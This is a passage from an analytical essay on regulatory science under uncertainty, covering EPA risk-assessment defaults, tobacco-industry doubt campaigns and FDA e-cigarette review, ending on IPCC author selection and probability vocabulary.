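EPA concedes that the original selection of the factors seems to have been "rather arbitrary", though later research gave them some support, and it warns that a reference dose may be uncertain by a factor of ten. Different EPA programmes have sometimes published different doses for the same chemical because their scientists chose different factors. These could be honest disagreements, but critics accused the agency of tampering with the science.

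The starting point also rewards weak experiments. If a dose harms one animal in ten, a group of 10 animals will show no harm 35% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a group of 50. A small study is therefore more likely to miss the harm and produce a higher "safe" dose. EPA now often avoids this by fitting a curve to all the results and using the lower end of the statistical range, so the greater uncertainty in a small study tends to lower the "safe" dose.

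### How to calculate a cancer risk

For cancer, EPA's usual default is that any dose carries some risk, since changes in a single cell could in theory start a tumour. EPA's *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005) set out a calculation that typically goes as follows:

1. Fit a curve to the animal results, convert the doses to human equivalents, and find the dose that causes tumours in an extra 10% of animals. Say that this is 4 mg per kilogram a day.
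2. Find the lower end of the confidence range for that dose, say 2 mg.
3. Draw a straight line from there down to zero risk at zero dose. Its slope is 0.1/2, or 0.05 per mg.
4. Multiply the slope by the dose people receive. Someone who takes in 0.0002 mg per kilogram a day has an estimated lifetime risk of 1 in 100,000.

This slope is an upper bound. Using the best estimate of 4 mg would halve the calculated risk, and the true risk at low doses might be zero. Quoting the result as the number of people a chemical will kill is therefore a misuse.

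### When evidence can replace a default

EPA's 2005 guidelines instruct assessors to examine the available evidence first and use defaults only to fill the remaining gaps. In its *Summary Response to Public Comments*, the agency described this as making the best use of data while keeping "health-protective defaults when data are absent".

Assessors assume by default that a chemical's cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, even at low doses. To abandon this assumption, they need enough evidence to establish the chemical's *mode of action*, the sequence of events by which it causes tumours, and to show that the assumption does not hold for that chemical. There must also be no sign that the chemical damages DNA or otherwise acts in a way that would make small doses dangerous. Assessors also assume by default that tumours in animals are relevant to humans, but a company can overcome this assumption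 by showing that the process behind the tumours does not occur in people.

In 1977 the Office of Technology Assessment reported estimates that saccharin could cause up to several thousand extra cancers a year, and warned that such calculations could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100. The FDA proposed a ban, which Congress suspended. Researchers later found that saccharin causes bladder tumours in rats because of the composition of rat urine, so the default assumption that animal results apply to humans had greatly exaggerated the danger. According to OEHHA, California's environmental health office, the International Agency for Research on Cancer reclassified the sweetener because of this finding in 1999, 22 years after the proposed ban.

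Regulators can also keep a default assumption after the evidence has turned against it. In 1998 EPA concluded that chloroform in drinking water probably has a safe threshold, but it still set its health goal at zero. An industry group that stood to gain sued, and in 2000 a federal appeals court struck down the goal because the law required EPA to use the best available science and EPA had not followed its own findings.

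Critics had complained from the start that the guidelines were vague. The Cato Institute objected that earlier drafts didn't make clear what data could overcome a default. The 2005 version is more specific, but people can still argue about whether the evidence on a mode of action is sufficient. A precise test like OSHA's would reduce those arguments, though it might have kept saccharin on the list for even longer.

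### Whether cautious assumptions add up to exaggeration

Several cautious assumptions, each reasonable alone, can together produce an extreme result. Suppose a risk estimate multiplies three uncertain quantities. For each one, an assessor uses a value that is ten times the middle estimate and has only a 5% chance of being too low. The combined result is 1,000 times the middle estimate. But if the quantities are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a combined value only 54 times the middle estimate would have a 5% chance of being too low. The assessor's result is nearly twenty times higher than that.

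A regulator might spend money on a trivial risk because the estimate for that risk contained more cautious assumptions than the estimate for a serious one. Commenters on the 2005 guidelines raised this problem and wanted EPA to calculate how much each default contributed to the final risk estimate.

Defenders reply that the other errors lead to underestimates of risk. An untested chemical usually gets no risk estimate, and in practice regulators then treat its risk as zero. Assessors also often ignore combinations, although asbestos and cigarette smoke together cause far more cancer than separate studies of each would suggest. Defenders add that underestimating a risk may be much worse than overestimating it. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) left the dispute unsettled and printed one essay in favour of "plausible conservatism" and another against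 it.

The calculation above is a strong argument against stacking upper bounds without saying so, but a weaker one against using defaults, because an agency can publish a middle estimate beside the cautious one and let the decision-maker choose how much protection to require.

### Who has to produce the evidence

A default assumption helps only if the law lets a regulator act on it. The side with the *burden of proof*, the duty to produce the evidence, loses when the evidence is unclear.

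| Law | Who has to show what | What happens without good data |
|---|---|---|
| US workplace safety law, since the 1980 Benzene decision | OSHA must show that workers face a significant risk | OSHA cannot set a stricter limit |
| US Toxic Substances Control Act, 1976 | EPA must show an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy | The chemical stays on sale |
| The same act, as amended in 2016 | EPA must still show an unreasonable risk, but can order tests more easily | Existing chemicals stay on sale, while EPA can hold back or restrict new ones |
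| REACH, the EU's chemicals law | The company must register the substance with safety data | The company may not sell it |
| California's Proposition 65 | Once a chemical is on the list, a business must warn people or show that exposure is low enough | The business must warn |

OSHA cut the workplace limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. As *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* explains, OSHA's policy was to reduce carcinogens as far as technology allowed, without asking whether actual levels posed a significant risk. The Supreme Court struck the limit down in the Benzene case. The leading opinion suggested that a risk of one in a thousand could well be significant and one in a billion clearly wasn't, and it allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions. OSHA brought back the same limit in 1987, but the ruling had forced it to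 estimate how much risk it was trying to prevent.

Requiring the regulator to prove a risk also makes doubt valuable to industry. A commentary in Project Syndicate describes "product defense" consultants, who look for flaws in every unwelcome study and call the evidence inconclusive. In 2014 the risk analyst Tony Cox told an OSHA hearing, on behalf of the American Chemistry Council, that the government had not shown a link between certain levels of silica dust and lung disease. The Guardian's *How a new AI tool could amplify doubt in pollution science* (2025) quotes a former OSHA official who says Cox looks for "perfect certainty". Cox denies this and says he favours acting on the best available information. The council has also funded his work on an AI tool that searches research papers for claims that mistake correlation for causation. Such a tool could improve research, but using it only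 on studies that find harm would be another form of cherry-picking.

Honest reviewers can also delay regulation. According to *Technological Solutions and Contested Interpretations of Scientific Results*, a US committee in the early 1980s advised postponing a tighter limit on diesel particles because the link to cancer was unproven. In 2012, the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified diesel exhaust as a cause of cancer.

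Under the 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act, EPA generally needed evidence that a chemical might be dangerous, or that exposure was substantial, before it could order the tests that would show whether it was dangerous. The Act let about 62,000 chemicals already on the market stay there without review. In 1991 a court threw out most of EPA's ban on asbestos, partly because the agency had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome remedy. The 2016 amendments removed the "least burdensome" requirement and made EPA reach a decision on each new chemical before anyone could sell it.

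REACH, which the EU adopted in 2006, reverses the burden of proof under the slogan "no data, no market", so a lack of evidence no longer keeps a product on the market. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it, and larger quantities require more data. But the company supplies the studies, so it can still choose favourable laboratories and methods, such as the insensitive rats used in research on bisphenol A. Authorities have also found gaps in many of the registration files. An independent party still has to check the evidence.

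Under Proposition 65, which Californian voters passed in 1986, the state can list a chemical because a named authoritative body, such as EPA or IARC, has formally classified it as a cause of cancer. A business must then warn people about exposure unless it can show that the lifetime risk is below 1 in 100,000. Companies can't stop a listing just by finding a few dissenting scientists, because the listing is based on an official classification.

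Relying on outside authorities works smoothly only if they agree. IARC classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015, and California listed it in 2017 although EPA had found it unlikely to cause cancer. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that the state could not force companies to print a warning that made a scientifically controversial claim. IARC judges the strength of the evidence that a substance can cause cancer, but does not estimate how many people it will affect. A law that relies on whichever body is most worried selects expert opinion in a way that favors caution.

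### Twelve experts on fine particles

All these laws require regulators to reduce the evidence to a single finding. In 2006 EPA tried keeping expert disagreement visible. It had interviewers question twelve experts about fine particles, the soot and other pollution small enough to travel deep into the lungs. Each expert estimated how much the annual death rate among US adults would fall if the concentration fell by one microgram per cubic metre, and gave an uncertainty range.

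Ten of the twelve experts were at least 90% sure that the particles cause deaths. The other two gave probabilities of 70% and 35%. EPA estimated the benefits of a tighter daily limit separately for each expert and published the results side by side, rather than merging the answers into a consensus. The estimated annual benefits in 2020 ranged from about $9 billion to about $76 billion, and the estimated cost was about $5.4 billion.

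The experts' estimates differed by a factor of eight, but the benefits exceeded the costs whichever expert was right. Even the lowest estimate supported the limit, so quoting it alone would not have helped an opponent. Publishing every answer is most useful when, as here, it shows that the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. It would be less help to the legislator with ten estimates of AI risk, because some are above her 10% threshold and others are below it.

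The figures could not determine the limit itself, because the law forbids EPA to consider costs when it sets national air quality standards. The exercise also did not bind later governments. In January 2026 EPA stopped assigning a dollar value in new rules to the health benefits of reducing fine particles, saying the estimates were too uncertain. Leaving a benefit out of the total has the same effect as valuing it at zero, and none of the twelve experts had estimated zero.

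### Assessments that take decades

An agency can have default assumptions and still take decades to finish an assessment. In 1991, EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which evaluates individual chemicals, published a cancer estimate for formaldehyde, a chemical used in wood products and many other goods. EPA began a revision in the late 1990s and released a draft in 2010, which a National Research Council committee severely criticised the following year. The agency's political leaders suspended the work in 2018, when a new draft was ready for review. EPA published the final assessment in August 2024.

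Dioxin took almost as long. EPA began reassessing it in 1991, and by 2012 had completed only the part about harms other than cancer.

Some of this was obstruction, but the 2011 committee also found real faults in the formaldehyde draft, including poor explanations of how EPA had chosen and weighed studies. Each round of review gave opponents another chance to ask for more, while the old estimate remained in place. A company that preferred the old estimate gained from every delay, whether or not the criticism was justified.

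A deadline would help, especially with a rule for what happens if the agency misses it. Proposition 65 has worked somewhat like this, because California can list a chemical without waiting for EPA if another authority has already classified it. Formaldehyde gas has been on the state's list since 1988.

### Changes since 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, "Restoring Gold Standard Science". Much of it resembles good advice from the Red Book, such as making federal science transparent and reproducible, reporting uncertainty, and using unbiased peer review. The order also discourages agencies from relying on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" unless the law requires them or they are otherwise relevant. This is a fair objection to stacked upper bounds, but an official could raise it against almost any cautious default.

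Much therefore depends on who decides, and the order puts political appointees in charge of alleged violations. The Guardian reported that the order lets them "correct scientific information" and discipline people. The Red Book committee had wanted independent scientists to review an assessment before the policy decision. Under the order, an appointee who answers to the president can overrule the assessment if its result is inconvenient.

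Trump also signed Executive Order 14300 that day, which directly targeted a default assumption. It told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation raises cancer risk in proportion to the dose. In 2021, the commission had rejected petitions to abandon that assumption. According to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, the order cited no new evidence and came with a plan to quadruple US nuclear capacity.

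According to the essay, EPA announced in July 2025 that it would close its research office, which ran IRIS, and its deputy administrator has since told staff in a memo to stop using IRIS assessments. The agency's policy offices will do the assessments instead. This removes a barrier between the people who estimate a risk and those who would have to regulate it. The move does not by itself corrupt the science, since the Red Book committee had accepted that assessors and policymakers could work in the same agency.

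Formaldehyde shows how much a single default can matter. In January 2025 EPA found that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, based partly on the IRIS assessment. In December it proposed to stop assuming that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, and to assume instead that air clean enough to prevent irritation would also prevent tumours. This would nearly double the concentration that EPA considers safe to breathe. The scientific case for a threshold is that the body produces some formaldehyde itself and that the tumours in rats' noses appeared mainly at doses that damaged the tissue.

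Both sides can cite experts. A National Academies panel concluded in 2023 that the evidence supported EPA's findings, but in 2024 some of the agency's own outside advisers criticised how it used them. The 2005 guidelines were supposed to settle such disputes by testing whether the evidence for a different mode of action is sufficient. They do not specify who should judge this when two panels disagree, so whoever runs the agency decides.

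## Tobacco: from disputed science to legal duties

In January 1964 a committee that the US tobacco industry had helped to choose reported that smoking causes lung cancer. No law required any particular response to such a finding, and Congress did not give a regulator general authority over cigarettes until 45 years later. Some later rules keep the industry away from policymakers, and others require companies to prove their case for new products. Independent experts disagree about e-cigarettes, and this dispute has exposed weaknesses in both kinds of rule.

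### How the companies created a controversy

In December 1953 American researchers reported that tar from cigarette smoke caused tumours when painted on the backs of mice. The heads of several large US tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York on 14 December to plan a response, and hired John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them to support science rather than shun it, and to use it to sow doubt.

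Three weeks later the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. The advertisement announced a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee and told readers that there was "no agreement among the authorities regarding what the cause is" of lung cancer. This was an early use of expert disagreement to reassure the public.

Some authorities did disagree. In the late 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher, who advised British tobacco manufacturers, suggested that a gene might make people both more inclined to smoke and more prone to cancer. Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues answered this kind of argument in 1959. Cigarette smokers had about nine times the lung cancer rate of nonsmokers. If smoking had no effect on lung cancer risk, and a gene carried by a share *s* of smokers and a smaller share *t* of nonsmokers multiplied a carrier's risk by *r*, smokers'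 risk would be (1 + *s*(*r* − 1))/(1 + *t*(*r* − 1)) times nonsmokers' risk. This ratio cannot exceed *s*/*t*, however large *r* is, so the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of nonsmokers carried it, at least 90% of smokers would have to carry it, and nobody had found such a gene.

Fisher seems to have believed his theory, and Clarence Cook Little, the research committee's scientific director, seems to have believed it too. Little was a geneticist who had long thought that cancer was largely hereditary. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how the industry paid for real research into other causes of disease, including Hueper's work on asbestos. *Inventing conflicts of interest* (Brandt, 2012) argues that the campaign depended on giving academics financial ties to the industry. *From the tobacco industry's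 uses of science for public relations purposes* recounts that by the 1970s the companies were also secretly funding social scientists to stir up debate about the benefits of smoking.

Inside the industry there was much less disagreement.

| What insiders wrote | What the companies told the public |
|---|---|
| 1953: a chemist at R.J. Reynolds concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer | 1954: there is "no proof" that smoking is one of the causes |
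| 1958: three British industry scientists visited US companies and laboratories, and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking causes lung cancer | The industry's research committee went on calling the cause unknown |
| 1963: the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson wrote that nicotine is addictive | 1994: the heads of seven companies told Congress they believed it was not |

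The 1958 visit was close to a private survey of experts, who nearly all agreed with each other while the companies were advertising disagreement. In 1969 someone at Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product".

Many of these documents became public through leaks and lawsuits in the 1990s. A 1998 settlement with US states dissolved three of the industry's research bodies. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* that the main companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking, nicotine and second-hand smoke. She relied heavily on the contrast between their private and public statements. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* explains that she also barred the companies from rebuilding the research bodies in any form. An appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009. Outsiders proved bad motives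 in this case, but they needed millions of pages of internal documents, and Kessler's ruling came 52 years after the Frank Statement.

### A committee that the industry could not call biased

In 1962 Luther Terry, the US Surgeon General, set up a committee to review the evidence on smoking. He gave health organisations, federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, a list of more than 150 candidates, and each could strike out any name without giving a reason. Terry also excluded anyone who had taken a public position on the question. The man he had picked to run the committee's staff lost the job after telling a newspaper that the evidence suggested tobacco was a health hazard. Terry then appointed ten scientists, about half of whom smoked.

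The industry could veto candidates it feared, but it could hardly call the committee biased after accepting every member. A veto might also exclude the best-informed candidates. This seems to have done little damage in 1962, because many capable pathologists, chemists and statisticians had never taken sides on smoking.

Before stating its conclusions, the committee set out five criteria for deciding whether a link was causal. It left the final weighing to scientific judgement.

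| Criterion | What the committee asked | Evidence on lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do different kinds of study agree? | Studies with different methods nearly all found a link |
| Strength | How large is the difference in risk? | In seven large studies, cigarette smokers' death rate was nearly 11 times that of nonsmokers |
| Specificity | Is the link closer with this disease than with others? | It was much closer than for most diseases |
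| Timing | Does the exposure come first? | People usually started smoking decades before they fell ill |
| Coherence | Does the link fit other known facts? | Heavier smokers had a higher risk, and people who quit had a lower one |

The committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men and that the more limited data on women pointed the same way. Male smokers also died of heart disease about 1.7 times as often as nonsmokers. The committee called causation unproven for heart disease, but thought it more prudent to assume that smoking was a cause than to wait until no uncertainty remained. It stated this default assumption separately from its scientific finding.

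Careful selection kept the committee from looking partisan, but its members still wrongly classed nicotine as habit-forming instead of addictive. A later Surgeon General corrected this in 1988.

In 1962 the tobacco industry could object to committee members, but around 2000 it could also help shape what a committee heard. The Institute of Medicine was reviewing possibly less harmful tobacco products for FDA. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* describes how Philip Morris asked to contribute as a "stakeholder", citing expert committees in Canada that included industry scientists. The committee invited several companies, which used lawyers and consultants to prepare their messages. The companies were satisfied with the report.

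### A finding without a duty

Terry had planned a second stage to recommend policies, but it never took place. The committee said only that the danger was serious enough to justify "appropriate remedial action".

In June 1964 the Federal Trade Commission announced that cigarette packets and advertisements would have to warn of death from cancer and other diseases. Congress overrode it the next year with a law that required only "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", and only on packets. The law barred the commission from requiring warnings in advertisements until 1969 and stopped states from requiring their own. The words "may be" were weaker than the finding of the Surgeon General's advisory committee, and companies later told juries that the label had warned smokers of the risk.

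Stronger measures came slowly. Cigarette advertisements disappeared from American television and radio in 1971. The FDA claimed authority over tobacco in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never granted it. The companies had lost the scientific argument in 1964 but could still sell cigarettes much as before, because no decision rule connected the finding to an action. The finding did help to reduce smoking, and the share of American adults who smoked fell from 42% in 1965 to 21% in 2009, but this was a slow response to a product that was killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

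### The fight over second-hand smoke

Evidence that smoke harms nonsmokers threatened the industry more directly, because it justified bans on smoking in workplaces and restaurants. A chapter published by the European Environment Agency traces the companies' influence on this research back to the 1970s and compares it with their methods in the 1950s. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of second-hand smoke. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the industry, 29 concluded that it was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

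EPA began its own assessment of second-hand smoke in the late 1980s. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe how Philip Morris, with help from Congressman Thomas Bliley, delayed the assessment by two and a half years through a strategy called "sand in the gears". EPA finished it in December 1992, classifying second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen and estimating that it caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American nonsmokers.

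EPA had combined 11 US studies of women who had never smoked. Those whose husbands smoked had 1.19 times the lung cancer risk of those whose husbands did not, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.35. Critics pointed out that an earlier draft had used the more usual 95% interval, which is wider and so more likely to include 1, the value for no effect. EPA answered that it only needed to test whether smoke raises the risk, since nobody expected it to prevent cancer. A one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false positive corresponds to a 90% interval.

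EPA gained very little by switching from a 95% to a 90% interval, and the switch made it look as if it had adjusted the test to get the answer it wanted. On a logarithmic scale, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate, so the published figures imply a standard error of about 0.079. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, so it would have run from about 1.02 to 1.39 and still excluded 1.

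Tobacco companies and growers sued EPA, and in July 1998 Judge William Osteen struck down the chapters on lung cancer. He found evidence for the charge that EPA had "cherry picked" its data, partly because it had set aside studies of exposure at work and in childhood. He also found that the agency had committed to a conclusion before doing the research and had not consulted an advisory group with industry members, which the law required it to do.

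An appeals court overturned his ruling in December 2002 because the report imposed no legal duty on anyone and so was not a decision that a court could review. The judges did not say whether EPA had chosen its studies fairly. Later evidence supported EPA's conclusion, and in 2006 the Surgeon General estimated that living with a smoker raises a nonsmoker's risk of lung cancer by 20–30%. But the ruling had stood for more than four years, during which opponents of smoking bans could say that a federal court had rejected the science. EPA could have weakened that attack by publishing its rules for selecting studies and its confidence level before it began, and then keeping to them.

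### Keeping the industry out of the room

By the 1990s internal documents had also shown governments how the industry used partnerships with them. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document for a large British-based company, which shows that tobacco companies knew voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing were ineffective. The companies promoted these agreements to head off binding laws and gain access to officials.

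Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, a treaty in force since 2005, responds to this by requiring governments to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines adopted in 2008 recommend that officials meet companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and that they make those meetings public. The guidelines also recommend that governments refuse partnerships and voluntary codes, and require companies to disclose activities such as lobbying. More than 180 countries and the European Union have joined the treaty. The United States signed it in 2004 but has never ratified it.

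Article 5.3 applies to a whole industry, so officials do not have to judge the motives of each company or scientist. That would be harsh for an industry with an ordinary record, but courts and historians had documented the tobacco industry's deception in detail. There is also a practical reason to treat companies and health groups differently. Sponsoring and criticising research is expensive, and according to the European Environment Agency's chapter, companies can probably afford coordinated campaigns more easily than health groups can.

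It is harder to decide who counts as part of the industry. In 2017 Philip Morris International began funding the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which described itself as independent. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* reports that one of its grantees told a New Zealand parliamentary committee that studies had not proved that smoke in cars causes disease. An official who reads Article 5.3 narrowly would hear such a witness, while one who reads it broadly might also exclude honest researchers with distant ties to the industry. Article 5.3 does not cover cherry-picking by people without industry ties, including the campaigners whom Siegel criticised for exaggerating the effects of brief exposure to smoke.

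### Making the company prove its case

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave FDA authority over tobacco. Before selling a new tobacco product, a company must show that doing so would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". If it fails, FDA "shall deny" the application, so doubt counts against the seller, as it does under the EU's chemicals law. As the Fifth Circuit explained in *Vertigo Vapor, L.L.C. v. FDA* (2026), FDA must weigh how likely existing users are to quit and how likely other people are to start. Cigarettes already on the market in February 2007 did not need permission, so the law put this burden on e-cigarette makers while leaving the deadliest products on sale.

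The result can depend on what FDA compares a product with. Suppose every smoker who switches to an e-cigarette gains 1 unit of health and every teenager who starts vaping loses *h* units. With a tobacco-flavoured e-cigarette, 1,000 smokers switch and 50 teenagers start vaping. With a mango-flavoured one, 1,100 smokers switch and 400 teenagers start. Compared with having no e-cigarette on the market, the mango flavour does more good than harm if *h* is below 2.75 (1,100/400). Compared with the tobacco flavour, it adds 100 smokers and 350 teenagers, so it is worth allowing only if *h* is below about 0.29 (100/350). Someone who thinks *h* is 1 would approve the mango flavour on the first comparison and reject it on the second.

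The FDA adopted the second comparison, known as the comparative efficacy standard. It authorised more than three dozen e-cigarettes, most tobacco-flavoured. By July 2025 it had authorised only six menthol ones. Companies complained that the agency had earlier suggested they would probably not need new long-term studies, then rejected applications for lacking the kind of evidence such studies provide.

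The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that complaint in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* in April 2025, holding that FDA had not unlawfully changed its position on what applicants had to show. The court called the public health test "inherently comparative", as quoted by FDA Law Blog. National Law Review reads the decision more narrowly, as letting FDA ask for such comparisons without making them a legal requirement for every product. The court did not decide whether the agency should have consulted the public before adopting its standard.

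### When the experts disagree in good faith

The dispute over e-cigarettes differs from the earlier one over smoking because many people on both sides want fewer deaths from tobacco and have no industry money. *E-cigarettes and the Multiple Responsibilities of the FDA* (Svirsky, Howard and Berman) describes prominent advocates of harm reduction who think the evidence that e-cigarettes are safer than cigarettes is incontrovertible, and that the FDA damages public health by being slow to say so.

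The most quoted number in the debate about e-cigarettes is Public Health England's 2015 estimate that they are about 95% less harmful than cigarettes. It came largely from a meeting at which about a dozen experts scored 12 nicotine products on 14 kinds of harm. The organisers used no formal criterion to recruit the experts and admitted that most of the scores lacked hard evidence. The estimate may be roughly right, but people who quote it seldom mention that it relied largely on the judgement of one small panel.

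Experts also disagree about flavours. FDA says that the range of flavours is one of the main reasons vaping is popular among young people. Bates, in *FDA vape regulation "untethered from reality"*, replies that young people prefer some flavours to others, but that no compelling evidence shows flavours cause them to start vaping. He adds that many young vapers would otherwise be smoking. The two sides differ over what teenagers would do if they could not buy flavoured vapes, which nobody can observe directly. A flavour ban could do harm if most of them would smoke instead, but it would do good if most would use no nicotine.

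Both sides have used evidence selectively. The Reason Foundation's *The FDA's flavored e-cigarette guidance could keep adult smokers from safer alternatives* complains that FDA's 2026 draft guidance relied on the 2017–2019 surge in youth vaping and did not adequately account for the decline since. In the 2025 survey, 5.2% of school students had vaped in the previous month, down from a peak of 20%. On the other side, staff of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World argued that flavours are not a main driver of youth vaping, citing a paper that had found flavours to be the third most common reason for it.

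Hemmerich and colleagues (2017), in *Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products*, examined key comments from the FDA's 2014 public consultation on limiting flavours. They concluded that opponents of regulation relied more often than supporters did on sources without peer review and with conflicts of interest. *Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations* found a similar pattern in 57 submissions to a New Zealand consultation on e-cigarettes. In industry submissions, 37% of sources had been peer reviewed and about 15.5% had ties to tobacco companies, compared with 64% and 4.3% in submissions from health organisations.

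*It will harm business and increase illicit trade* (Evans-Reeves, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2014) found that four tobacco companies could cite no independent, peer-reviewed evidence for their economic arguments in a 2012 British consultation on plain cigarette packets. Their submissions nonetheless ran to 1,521 pages, according to *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation*.

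Like Tran and colleagues' citation counts for AI rules, these figures cannot show whether either side chose its sources fairly. Research with industry ties can also be sound, and in New Zealand, 11 of the 18 sources with such ties that industry cited had passed peer review. Even so, a regulator who only counted the pages or arguments on each side would have overestimated the evidence against the rules.

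### A standard that keeps moving

In March 2026 FDA explained its approach in draft guidance, *Flavored Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems (ENDS) Premarket Applications*. The guidance proposes that the more risk a flavour poses to young people, the stronger the evidence of benefit to adults should be. This resembles the principle that the amount of evidence a regulator requires should depend on how much harm a wrong decision would do.

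But FDA's draft guidance did not define the steps on its scale. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2026) asked FDA to define terms such as a "relatively small" benefit and to set scientific cut-offs. Chaffee, Green and colleagues (2026), in *FDA should drop its draft guidance*, opposed allowing any more flavours onto the market on this basis, while Bates thought the agency exaggerated the danger. A coalition of health groups wanted the burden of proof to stay firmly on the applicant, according to ADA News' *ADA urges FDA to reconsider proposed pathway for flavored e-cigarette authorizations*. Without defined steps, all of these parties can argue for their own position in each future decision.

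Two months later the agency authorised its first fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes, mango and blueberry products from a small company called Glas. *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Perrone, 2026) reports that smokers who used these flavours were not significantly more likely to switch away from cigarettes than those who used a tobacco flavour. FDA said that Glas did not have to show an added benefit because young people were unlikely to use the products, which buyers must unlock with a phone app that checks their age.

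That reasoning can be consistent with the law. In the example above, a lock that kept out every teenager would make the mango flavour worth allowing whatever the value of *h*. But the published evidence is weak. FDA's memo was six pages long, compared with more than 90 for Juul's menthol products the year before. It did not give the number of smokers in Glas's study, so readers cannot tell whether the flavours offer no extra benefit or the study was too small to find one. If 25% of smokers switch with mango and 20% with tobacco flavour, a study with 100 people in each group has only about a 13% chance of finding a significant difference, while one with 2,000 in each has about a 97% chance.

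The timing also raised suspicion. FDA scientists had authorised several Glas flavours in February, but a senior official blocked the decision. The agency reversed course during Commissioner Marty Makary's last full week in office. He resigned after months of criticism from the industry, and tobacco companies had been lobbying the White House for looser rules on flavours. None of this proves that politics decided the case, but a full account of the evidence would have made political influence easier to rule out.

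On 19 August 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out a group of FDA denials because the agency had never put its stricter comparative efficacy standard to public consultation. FDA had publicly declined to set fixed criteria and promised to judge each product individually. The judges found that in practice it applied the standard to every flavoured product, and that internal memos suggested its staff had no discretion to depart from it. Tobacco Law Blog's *Fifth Circuit Finds FDA's Flavored ENDS PMTA Standard Requires Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026) notes that another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had reached the opposite conclusion nine days earlier. Because FDA had not consulted the public on its decision rule, companies had a way to overturn denials without showing that their products were good for public health.

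Precise laws can cause delay too. The day before, the Fifth Circuit had upheld the postponement of picture warnings that Congress had ordered for cigarette packets 17 years earlier. Willett (2026) explained in the court's opinion that the 2009 Act lists nine warning statements, but FDA's rule called for eleven.

The burden of proof also works only if the regulator enforces it. In July 2026 paediatricians, health groups and parents sued FDA over a new policy that, they said, lets e-cigarettes enter the market without the review the law requires, according to Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*. Companies owned by Altria and R.J. Reynolds complained that FDA's reviews take years longer than the legal deadline while illegal Chinese products are sold widely, according to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*. If that is true, the system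 penalises the companies that obey it. Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit* reports that FDA's new policy was still in force at the start of October, when the maker of a flavoured e-liquid told the court that reversing it could force its products off the market.

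## Climate: assessment panels and the price of carbon

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has summarised climate science since 1988 for governments that want very different things from it, and its central findings have changed slowly. Between 2017 and 2025, by contrast, the US government's official price for the damage done by a ton of carbon dioxide went from about $50 to between $1 and $7, back to about $50, and up to $190, before the government stopped using it. Much of that change came from choices that each new administration was free to revise.

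### Choosing authors and answering critics

The IPCC assesses published studies and does no research of its own. Under its procedures (IPCC, 2013), governments and observer organisations nominate authors. An elected bureau then chooses the teams, aiming to reflect the range of scientific views, and reports to member governments on how it chose. The 2021 report on physical science had 234 authors from 64 countries, 63% of them new to the IPCC. Governments have some indirect influence over the selection because they elect the bureau, but none of them can strike out a candidate as the Tobacco Institute could in 1962.

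Experts review the drafts twice, and governments join in the second round. According to the IPCC, 1,891 experts and 47 governments reviewed the 2021 report and sent about 78,000 comments. An author can still reject a sound objection, but anyone can now read the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

Authors must also record valid scientific views that "cannot be reconciled with a consensus view", according to Skea (2025), the IPCC's chair. Because the duty covers only "valid" views, the authors have to decide which dissent to include. De Melo-Martín and Intemann distrust this kind of judgement, but here a dissenter whose view is rejected can at least point to the authors' published response.

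### A fixed vocabulary

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, gave ordinary words fixed meanings:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

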